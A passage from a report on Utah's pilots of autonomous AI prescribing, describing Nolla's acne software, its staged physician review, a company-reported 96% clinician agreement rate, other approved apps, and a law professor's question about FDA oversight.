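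Choosing from a fixed menu is masking, since the software can't order anything that isn't on it. The hazards are also milder than with Doctronic's list, which includes blood thinners. But Nolla's software has to diagnose the condition itself, whereas a renewal rests on a diagnosis that a clinician has already made. Even with the menu, a patient with some other skin disease could get a permitted acne cream, and the harm would be a delay in the right treatment.

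Physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes by itself and physicians review its decisions daily. After that, they check a weekly sample. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. This figure comes from the company, so it needs the same caution as Doctronic's. The pilot runs until October 2027.

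Utah also approved August AI, an app for routine renewals, and Expect Fitness, which will design pelvic-floor exercise plans. Neither pilot had begun by early October. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators, which could address the weakness of relying on a company's own physicians. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and questioned whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.
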